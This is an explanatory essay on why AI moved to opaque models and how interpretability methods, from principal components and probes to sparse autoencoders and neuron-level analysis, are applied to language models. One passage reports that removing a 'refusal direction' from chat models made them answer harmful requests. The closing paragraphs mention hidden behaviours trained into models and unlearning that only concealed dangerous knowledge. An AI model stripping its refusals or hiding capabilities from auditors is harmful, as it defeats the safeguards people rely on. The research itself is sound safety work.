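Biologists want to predict how a cell responds when they change the activity of one or more of its genes, because they can't test every combination in the laboratory. Several groups have trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells, partly for this purpose. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested five of these networks and two other deep-learning models against deliberately simple baselines.

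One test used data from an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes together. Seven deep-learning models were trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and then predicted the effects of the other pairs. A simple baseline added the two genes' separate effects on a logarithmic scale. For example, if raising gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and raising gene B triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold increase when both are raised. All seven models had larger errors than this baseline.

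The sum is simple and interpretable, but it cannot predict which pairs of genes have a joint effect that differs from their separate effects combined, and those are the pairs biologists find most interesting. The deep-learning models were supposed to find such pairs, but they did no better than a baseline that predicted no change. In a further test, on genes whose changes were not in the training data, none of the models consistently beat a linear model or even the average effect of the other genes.

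Henry Miller and colleagues replied later that year that the usual scores partly explained this result. Most genes hardly respond to a given change, so a prediction close to the average scores well while missing the few that do. With scores that gave more weight to the responding genes, they found that deep-learning models did outperform uninformative baselines such as the average. The results suggest that these networks had not yet learned much about how genes combine, perhaps because so few combinations have been tested, but they do not establish that cells are that simple.

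### Pictures, speech and language

No simple model comes close to the accuracy of neural networks on photographs, speech or general language. Eigenfaces was far less accurate than FaceNet on news photographs. Word-matching formulas can still find an exact term better than many embeddings, but they cannot translate a page or answer a question about it.

Rudin's argument applies less well to images, because individual pixels mean so little by themselves. "Has asthma" means the same thing for every patient, while the 500th pixel may be part of a nose in one photograph and a curtain in the next. A rule about that pixel's brightness would be easy to read but useless. A useful model has to build its own features from the pixels, and people find those features hard to name. Image labels also involve little chance, since nearly everyone agrees on whether a photograph shows a cat. A model that ignores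 the details therefore loses accuracy that another model can gain.

An interpretable model for pictures would probably have to be complicated. In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs that it has stored as typical. It can show, for example, that it identified a species because the head in the new photograph resembles a stored head and the wing resembles a stored wing. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. A person can follow the last step, which adds up the resemblances. But the earlier layers, which measure how alike two heads are, are as opaque as those of any other network, so the person may see which heads matched without knowing whether the match was based on the beaks, the colours or the light.

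## Was the turn to opaque models inevitable?

Nobody has built a readable model that recognises photographs or writes text as well as a large neural network, but that doesn't prove it was impossible. People usually explain the turn to opaque models in one of three ways: benchmarks rewarded little besides accurate predictions, neural networks made better use of growing amounts of data and computing power, or the world is complicated, so any model that predicts it well must be complicated too. Different benchmarks might have led researchers somewhere else if benchmarks were the main cause, but if the cause was the complexity of the world, opaque models would probably have won on any benchmark that rewarded accuracy.

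### What the contests rewarded

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the importance of benchmarks back to DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its managers often lacked the expertise to assess the AI projects they funded, and some judged projects partly by how nervous the presenters looked. In 1985 one manager, Allen Sears, proposed that research groups instead compete for the highest accuracy on unseen data. The winner would get the grant, and every group would have to share its methods.

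The first contest, in 1987, compared a rule-based speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University with a statistical one from the company BBN. BBN's program used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states, each with different probabilities of producing particular sounds. It won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach beat the rules decisively. The contests tested learning against rules more directly than anything in IBM's early speech work, although they covered one task and programs were scored only on how many words they got right.

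The contest favoured learning over rules, whether or not people could read the resulting models. Several kinds of model remained competitive for about 25 years afterwards. Decision trees and other models that people could inspect were fashionable in the 1980s and early 1990s, followed by support vector machines. Neural networks had lost ground by the early 2000s, and research on them took off only in 2013. Benchmarks of some kind are older than the contest, dating from the late 1950s according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Rewarding accuracy can't have been enough by itself to cause the move to opaque models, or it would have happened much sooner.

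Koch and Peterson argue that other standards limited the influence of benchmarks during those years. Researchers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favoured methods that learned from little data. Following the leading theories, they also valued fast computation or simple models. These standards weakened once large neural networks began to win on benchmarks. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a loop in which benchmarks favoured deep learning, and the opacity of deep learning then made other kinds of evaluation harder. A reviewer can check whether the questions in a decision tree make medical sense, but has little to examine in a network with 60 million parameters except its score.

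*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 influential papers from 2008–2009 and 2018–2019 and recorded what each one presented as a strength. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, more than any other value. Efficiency appeared in 84%, so researchers cared about more than accuracy, but interpretability was not among the six most common values. The count records what researchers chose to emphasise, which may differ from what got their papers accepted.

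The contest that did most for neural networks used ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Dotan and Milli (2019) report in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that no deep networks took part in the contest's first two years, when the lowest error rate was 25.8%. In 2012 AlexNet, the only deep network in the contest, won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks.

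Researchers did not expect the turn to opaque models. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), most had regarded deep networks as computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the change might have taken many more years or might still not have happened.

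Without ImageNet, the turn to opaque models seems more likely to have come later than not at all. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four computer vision contests with deep networks in the 16 months before AlexNet's victory, and networks were also producing promising results in speech recognition. These successes had much less influence than ImageNet, but more of them would probably have changed people's minds eventually.

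Benchmarks were also partly a result of other changes. Some of the language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) thought benchmarks came with methods from statistics and machine learning. Others saw them as a way to keep track of progress once the field grew too large for everyone to know one another.

### Data and graphics cards

AlexNet's design was close to that of LeNet, a network from 1989, and the main difference was size. Koch and Peterson give LeNet about 10,000 parameters and AlexNet 60 million. AlexNet's designers could fit that many parameters to 1.3 million photographs because they used graphics cards, which manufacturers had developed for video games and film effects. Andrew Ng and his students had shown in 2007 that neural networks train much faster on such cards. Building special chips for the purpose had been too expensive. Other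 kinds of model could not make as much use of the cards or the extra data.

This explains the timing much better than benchmarks do. It also suggests that luck played a part, since researchers got cheap hardware suited to neural networks because many people wanted to play video games.

Greater scale does not automatically favour opaque models. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) argued that neat formulas like those of physics would never describe language, noting that even an incomplete, informal grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. Researchers should instead accept that complexity and learn from huge collections of text. But the paper did not recommend complicated models. It favoured a representation that keeps all the data instead of summarising it with a fixed set of parameters. A simple example is a table of how often each word follows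 each short phrase, in which anyone can look up an entry. Such a table is of little use for phrases that are not in the data, however, and neural networks handle those much better.

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat those that rely on built-in human knowledge. One of his examples is the chess computer that defeated the world champion in 1997 through massive search. People had designed much of how it judged positions, so more computing power helped a program whose parts its designers could explain. Sutton's argument is good evidence that methods able to use more computation tend to win, but those methods don't have to be opaque.

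Another objection, from Dotan and Milli, is that the winner of a contest depends on how much data it provides. One model may be better with little data and another with a lot, as with naive Bayes and logistic regression. In 2010, an older image contest had 19,737 pictures in 20 categories, while ImageNet had more than 1.4 million in 1,000 categories. When Jia Deng and colleagues presented ImageNet in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would attempt thousands of kinds of object before programs could recognise one well. After 2012, many researchers took it for granted that progress meant larger datasets and more computation. The computing power used for leading results, which had been doubling about every two years, began to double every three and a half months.

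Dotan and Milli point out that this way of judging models ignores drawbacks such as energy use and the loss of privacy. Stricter limits on either might have made smaller models more attractive. This way of judging models also suited the companies with the most data and computers. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation guarantees some improvement, while nobody can predict when a new idea will come.

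Researchers knew they were giving up some understanding of their models. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award in 2017, they compared deep learning to alchemy because so few people understood why it worked. Yann LeCun, who had designed LeNet, replied that avoiding a successful method because it lacks a theory is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

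### Legg's theorem

Some mathematics supports the explanation based on the world's complexity. Suppose a program sees the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict each new digit. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) defines a universally reliable predictor as one that eventually predicts correctly on every sequence a computer could generate. Ray Solomonoff described a method that can do this, but no computer can carry it out. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked how close a simple program could come to doing the same.

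Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor in the same way. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only a finite number of mistakes and is right from then on. It can use unlimited time, memory and data. Legg proved that if a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity n or less, then

$$K(p) > n-c$$

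where K(p) is the complexity of p and c is a constant that does not depend on n or p. A predictor that can learn all sequences up to a high complexity must therefore be very complex itself.

To prove this, we can construct a sequence for any predictor by making each digit the opposite of its prediction, so that it gets every digit wrong. If its first prediction is 0, the sequence starts with 1. If it then predicts another 1 given that 1, the next digit is 0. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor's complexity were much less than n, this would be one of the sequences it was supposed to learn.

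The theorem applies only to a predictor that learns *all* sequences up to a given complexity. It does not mean, as people sometimes think, that predicting complex data requires a complex model. Legg shows in the same paper that simple programs can learn some complex sequences. A program that always predicts 0 will learn a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless zeros. Another short program can learn any sequence that repeats the same block of digits, however long and random the block is.

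The sequences that make this so hard are very unusual. Legg proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first n digits in fewer than 2^n steps whenever n is large enough. For 100 digits, that allows more than 10^30 steps. A sequence that takes longer is practically impossible to compute, so it is a poor model of ordinary text or photographs.

The short predictor is also impractical, because it runs every program up to n digits long for 2^(n+1) steps each to predict the digit after the first n. A predictor with limited time may well need a lot of stored knowledge, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

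Legg does not discuss interpretability, and a long program is not always opaque. To show that his limit is close to the best possible, he describes a predictor whose complexity is only slightly above n. It consists of short instructions and one enormous number, the count of programs up to n digits long that keep producing output forever. The predictor runs all programs up to that length side by side until that many have produced enough digits, then follows one that matches the sequence so far. A person can understand every step and say exactly what the number means, although nobody could calculate it for a large n.

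Another of Legg's theorems is more closely related to opacity. It concerns proofs that a particular program can learn every sequence up to complexity n. In any consistent formal system able to express such claims, nobody can prove one once n exceeds a limit, which Legg puts at around 1,000, even if the claim is true. He concluded that developing very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental. But the theorem rules out proofs of only this one extremely strong claim. It doesn't prevent people from proving weaker claims about a program or understanding why it gave a particular answer.

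### From complicated data to unreadable numbers

Much of the informal debate has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, where people often complain that modern AI systems are "giant inscrutable matrices". Programmers who think this was inevitable often begin their argument with the fact that a picture or a sound reaches a computer as a long list of numbers. The program has to weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence and give its answer as probabilities, such as 80% apple and 20% tomato. They conclude that any successful program will amount to one huge table of numbers, or several tables with non-linear steps between them. They add that such methods outperformed logic-based ones in the 1990s, and that each generation has been harder to understand than the last.

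A huge table has to be an opaque one only if the inputs mean little by themselves. This is true of pixels and moments of sound but not of medical records. A naive Bayes filter also weighs many pieces of evidence to produce a probability, but each of its weights belongs to a word, so people can interpret it.

The historical case for inevitability is also overstated. Hand-written rules held the highest published score for classifying Reuters news stories throughout the 1990s. Some newer methods were also at least as easy to interpret as older ones. Topic models came after latent semantic analysis (LSA) and are easier to interpret. Fisherfaces were more accurate than eigenfaces and no more opaque.

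In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn attributes the difficulty of interpreting large language models to their subject matter rather than to their matrices. People can write about anything that exists or might exist, so a model that predicts all human writing as well as GPT-4 would have to represent an enormous range of things. 1a3orn expects any such model to be hard to interpret at first, whatever its design.

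1a3orn also argues that general intelligence probably requires many simple connected units. Intelligent animals have brains of this kind, and decades of work on other designs have produced nothing comparable. Among systems built from such units, matrices may be the easiest to study, because researchers can copy them exactly and read every number. Brain-like units that fire at different times, or hardware that stores its weights physically, would be harder to examine.

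This is a good argument that a model of all human writing must contain a lot of information, but a weaker one that the information must be in a form nobody can read. An encyclopedia also covers a vast range of subjects, yet people can find the entry on tyres. However, an encyclopedia can't write a letter or continue a story, and nobody has shown that a model organised like one could. 1a3orn does not consider matrices permanently unreadable, and compares them to Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, which looked like a mass of numbers until Johannes Kepler found the laws behind them.

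In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) thinks it may be possible to write a short, elegant program for intelligence, but that the program would change as it learned until it looked like noise. A commenter's explanation is that programmers would either have to write facts such as "tyres are usually black" into the code, which would make it hopelessly long, or the code would have to learn them. The code for training GPT-3 was also fairly short, but GPT-3 was still opaque.

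Wyeth calls the essay speculative and offers several reasons, including Legg's theorem. Another comes from data compression. A very short program can reproduce a million repetitions of "01" because they follow an obvious pattern. Once a description is as short as possible, no pattern remains that could make it shorter, so it looks random. If understanding something means compressing it, an extremely good model of the world might therefore look like noise.

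Current neural networks are nowhere near that limit. Two FaceNet networks had comparable accuracy although one had almost 19 times as many parameters as the other, so the larger one was far from fully compressed. Data can also look random and still be readable. A compressed text file looks like noise, but the right program can recover the text.

Wyeth also mentions Manuel Blum's theorem that for some problems there is always a faster program. Another commenter explains that the faster programs replace long calculations with stored answers. This would fit Wyeth's view that better programs tend to become more complicated, but the theorem concerns problems that mathematicians constructed for the proof, and ordinary prediction may not resemble them.

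### Do labels make a model readable?

People who want a readable alternative often suggest models based on logic or probability. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth (2022) argues that these models only look easier to understand. The standard example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use. Either can make the pavement wet, which makes it slippery. The diagram seems clear because each part has a familiar name.

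But the calculations don't use those names. If you replace "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings of letters, the model gives the same answers, but nobody can tell what it is about. The same diagram could describe how the season affects exercise and room temperature, which affect sleep and, through it, the next day's work. Wentworth says that interpreting a model means finding what its parts correspond to in the world, and that this is just as hard for an unlabelled part of a probability model as for a neuron.

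A reply on the same page accepts the point but calls the title too strong, because the number of unlabelled parts matters. A model that needs five is clearly easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same job, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable. Today's probability models mostly have few parts because people build them by hand for small problems. One that covered as much as a language model might need billions of parts learned from data.

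Wentworth's argument applies best to parts of a model that nobody measures directly, such as the factors in a film recommender, where quite different names can fit the same predictions. It applies less well to inputs. In a spam filter, the label "winner" is accurate because the program sets that feature by checking whether the message contains the word. Input labels can still mislead, as "heart rate" did in the pneumonia data, where a zero meant a normal pulse.

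### Building differently or accepting less

Some participants in the debate reject inevitability because engineers can restrict how they build a system. A programmer who follows strict rules from the start can often prove that a program is secure, whereas proving this for an arbitrary program from the internet may be hopeless. Even very simple rules can produce behaviour that is hard to predict. One such rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Repeating this from 7 reaches 1 after 16 steps, but mathematicians have spent decades trying to prove that every starting number eventually reaches 1. On this view, engineers should use only methods that never produce parts with such unpredictable behaviour.

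This approach works for many kinds of software, but nobody has yet used it to match a neural network on photographs or general text. The number example also shows that a person can read every rule in a program and still not know how it will behave.

A less demanding proposal is to let the program learn freely but make it store the results in a known format, such as a separate record for each concept. People would then know where to look, even if there were a billion records. LSA suggests that a known format is not enough, since most of its factors have no clear meaning. Stricter formats have sometimes given clearer results, as when Lee and Seung banned negative numbers in their work on faces. It was therefore not obvious in advance that a learning program's results would be unreadable, and researchers had some reason to hope for clearer ones.

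People could also choose an interpretable method even though it works less well. One participant argues that if opaque systems are likely to be disastrous and logic-based ones are not, everyone should agree to use the logic-based ones. The usual reply is that logic-based systems are so far behind that this would amount to stopping AI development worldwide. The pneumonia researchers in Pittsburgh chose an interpretable method on a smaller scale when they decided against neural networks. A hospital can make that decision by itself, but a company that gave up opaque methods for its general language model would probably lose its customers to competitors, unless the competitors had agreed to do the same.

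## What remains of these methods in present language models?

People who train large language models still use low-rank matrices because they reduce the computing needed to adapt a model to a new task. People who study the models still use principal components and weighted sums, and in 2025 these simple tools often did as well as far more complex ones.

### Training a small correction

Much of a language model consists of large tables of parameters that multiply its vectors. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 parameters. A company that wants a model to answer in its own style could continue training all of them, but that takes a lot of memory, and the company would have to store a full copy of the model for every style. In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft proposed freezing the table, W, and training only a correction to it:

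$$W' = W + BA$$

Hu and colleagues called the method LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. A reduces each vector from 4,096 numbers to 8, and B turns those 8 into a correction with 4,096 numbers. B starts as all zeros, so the correction has no effect until training changes it. After training, an engineer can add BA to W, and the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

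LoRA keeps the original table and restricts only the change to a low rank, whereas latent semantic analysis (LSA) compresses its original table. There is no known table of ideal changes for a singular value decomposition (SVD) to approximate, so the program fits A and B by gradient descent, much as a recommender fits its factors.

On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA reduced the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In a test of turning questions into database queries, the model adapted with LoRA was 73.4% accurate, compared with 73.8% for training every parameter. In a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, LoRA scored higher, with 91.7% compared with 89.5%.

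LoRA does less well when the model has a lot to learn. In 2024 Dan Biderman and colleagues found that it usually fell short of full training on programming and mathematics, though the model lost less of its ability at other tasks. The changes from full training had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than people normally use for LoRA. A 2025 study by John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full training if it corrected every layer and the dataset was small enough for the correction to absorb.

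A LoRA correction is much smaller than the table it changes, but it isn't readable. Many other pairs of tables have the same product BA, so its eight factors, like those of a film recommender, have no fixed meaning.

### Directions in a model's activations

A trained model uses the same parameters for every text, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, vary with the input. Each layer produces a vector of activations for each word, and researchers can collect these vectors and analyse them like any other table of data.

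Researchers still use principal component analysis (PCA) to study the activations of language models. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark gave language models simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. When they plotted the activations on the first two principal components, the true and false statements mostly formed separate groups. This was encouraging because PCA doesn't use the labels, but it depended on the statements being otherwise very similar. In more varied text, the leading components may reflect the topic or the length of a sentence, just as the leading eigenfaces often reflect the lighting.

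With labels, it is possible to look for a particular distinction directly. The simplest method subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other. Here is an example with two activations per statement:

| Statement | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True | 4, 1 | 11 |
| True | 6, 3 | 15 |
| False | 1, 2 | 1 |
| False | 3, 4 | 5 |

The activations for true statements average (5, 2) and those for false statements average (2, 3), so the difference of means is (3, −1). A statement's score is the dot product of its activations with this difference. The point halfway between the averages scores 8, so the program labels any statement that scores above 8 as true. Fisherfaces use a similar direction but correct it for how much the examples vary within each group.

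Researchers can also use the difference to change what a model does. Adding (3, −1) to the activations of the last false statement gives (6, 3), the same activations as one of the true statements. Researchers can also remove the direction by subtracting the part of each vector that lies along it. The vectors for the first true and first false statements then become (0.7, 2.1), and those for the other two become (1.5, 4.5), so no later step can separate true statements from false ones.

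In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. Removing this direction made the models answer most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is strong evidence that the models used the direction, at least for requests like those in the tests.

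A linear probe is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, trained on a language model's activations. Training fits all the probe's weights together, whereas the difference of means calculates each one separately. A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract the information, but not that the model uses it.

Suppose the next layer in the small example uses only the first number plus three times the second. This gives 4 + 3 = 7 for the first true statement and 1 + 6 = 7 for the first false one. The other two statements each give 15. A probe would label all four statements correctly, but this layer cannot distinguish true from false. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

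Even an untrained network can pass on much of the information in its input. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random parameters. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. A sensible check on a probe is therefore to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

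### Many directions, few of them active

PCA cannot find more directions than an activation vector has numbers. A language model may represent many more concepts, because only a few matter in any one sentence. With two numbers, it could give three concepts the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. The activations identify the concept when only one is present, but the vectors cancel out when all three are equally present. PCA would return two directions at right angles, so it could match at most one of the three.

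Researchers call this kind of sharing superposition. It became the leading explanation for neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to understand, and its researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which look for many directions that are rarely active. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rebuilds a vector of activations x from a longer list of amounts f:

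$$f=\max(0,\,Ex+b),\qquad \hat x = Df+c$$

E and D are tables of parameters, b and c are lists of constants, and each column of D is one of the directions. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The second term penalises every amount above zero, so the network rebuilds each vector from only a few directions. The amounts cannot be negative, as in Lee and Seung's factorisation of faces, but the directions can contain negative numbers.

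In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million directions on its Claude 3 Sonnet model. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active for each token (a word or part of a word). One direction was active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers raised its activation far above the normal range, the model produced text describing itself as the bridge.

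However, the rebuilt activations leave out a lot. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with the rebuilt ones usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people had missed this because researchers reported the drop in performance in a way that made it look small.

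The descriptions of the directions can also be misleading. A May 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, examines how a model names the colour of grass. Two of the active directions respond to similar text about green and make similar words more likely, but they affect the model's behaviour differently.

### The simple baselines of 2025

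If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, they should help people detect and control those concepts. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues tested this in January 2025 with AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts. They took the concepts from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder directions in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, and had a language model write examples with and without each concept.

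The detection score in the table is the AUC, here the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it. The steering score measures how well each method makes the model bring the concept into its answers. A language model judged whether each answer included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The score runs from 0 to 2, and an answer that fails completely on any of these criteria gets 0.

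| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (an instruction in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder direction chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder direction chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Using labelled examples to choose the direction nearly closed the gap in detection. This suggests that many directions had the wrong description, or that another direction matched the concept better. The detection test may also have been too easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Prompting was clearly the best way to steer the models, and a LoRA correction trained for each concept scored 0.615.

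Later in 2025 Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov partly explained the poor steering scores by pointing out that a direction that responds to a concept in the input may do little to produce that concept in the output. When they left out directions with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which sparse autoencoders would make better probes. They used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, and tested the probes with few examples, far more examples of one answer than the other, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts. They compared probes on autoencoder directions with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose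 the most promising method. Adding the autoencoder probes to the choices did not consistently improve test scores, although these probes did best on some datasets.

This design was fairer than counting wins, because with 113 datasets a new method will win on some by luck. The researchers also looked for other benefits. One autoencoder direction seemed to expose wrong labels in a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, but ordinary probes could do the same.

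In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results for detecting harmful requests and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has had the same problem in practice. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, notes from an interview with two Goodfire staff, mentions that classifiers trained on raw activations sometimes did better at finding harmful intent, personal data and invented facts.

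These tests all used concepts that the researchers had already chosen, which is where labelled examples help most. Kenny Peng and colleagues replied in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for. A probe needs someone to choose the concept first, while an autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts that people can then check.

### Removing most of the connections

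In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described an attempt to train transformers to have readable parts, instead of searching for such parts in a finished model. Training forces nearly all the parameters to be zero, and in the most extreme case only about one in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a person has far fewer paths to follow.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers removed every part of the model that the task didn't need and could understand how the rest worked. Two neurons in an early layer detect the quotation mark and its kind, and a later attention step copies the kind to the end of the text. Across a set of simple tasks, the parts needed were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

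These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger ones gave a better combination of ability and readability, but the researchers had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Gao said they were at most as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model.

### A second look at neurons

Other researchers have returned to the neurons of ordinary models. In a transformer, a neuron computes one number from the current vector, then adds its own fixed vector multiplied by that number. The number can be positive or negative, and the two signs, or poles, can have different roles. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons, which need no extra training, describe a model's activity as sparsely as the directions from sparse autoencoders.

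In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. A well-known neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape that both share.

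Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, but it studied a different model with weaker tools.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one job that grew, but a reader who saw only the final list of texts might count two. He calls the audit preliminary and says the figure changes with how many weak responses the researcher includes.

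Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested some of these ideas on a newer Qwen model, a mixture of experts that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison because it is rarely about the same subject. Some neurons still had several unrelated roles.

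*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

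Researchers have used the J-lens to read what a neuron adds. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to identify concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The J-lens measures how small changes in the activations affect later ones and averages the results over many texts. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved it by sorting the activations into clusters and giving less weight to clusters with poor readings. The improved version is still a single table at each layer, so reading a concept still requires only dot products.

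### From readable parts to a whole model

A description of one neuron covers a very small part of what the model does with a token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep per token for their loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

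Even with a correct description of all 286,000 neurons, a person would still have to work out how they combine. They form about 41 billion pairs, and although most pairs may not matter, nobody knows in advance which ones do. A naive Bayes filter just adds up its weights, but later layers in a transformer apply non-linear steps to a neuron's output, so its effect can depend on the output of other neurons. The attention steps that move information between words also need a separate explanation.

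Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so people could interpret them individually, but no single neuron contained the fact.

*Media Monitor* also reports several researchers' doubts about Cammarata's essay. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

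Descriptions based on ordinary text may also fail on unusual text, where people most need a warning. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing these descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to get round a model's safety training, and on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. A useful explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than they could by just reading the prompt.

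Neurons can be useful without being fully explained. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. In models trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, they helped show that most of the methods tested had apparently hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.
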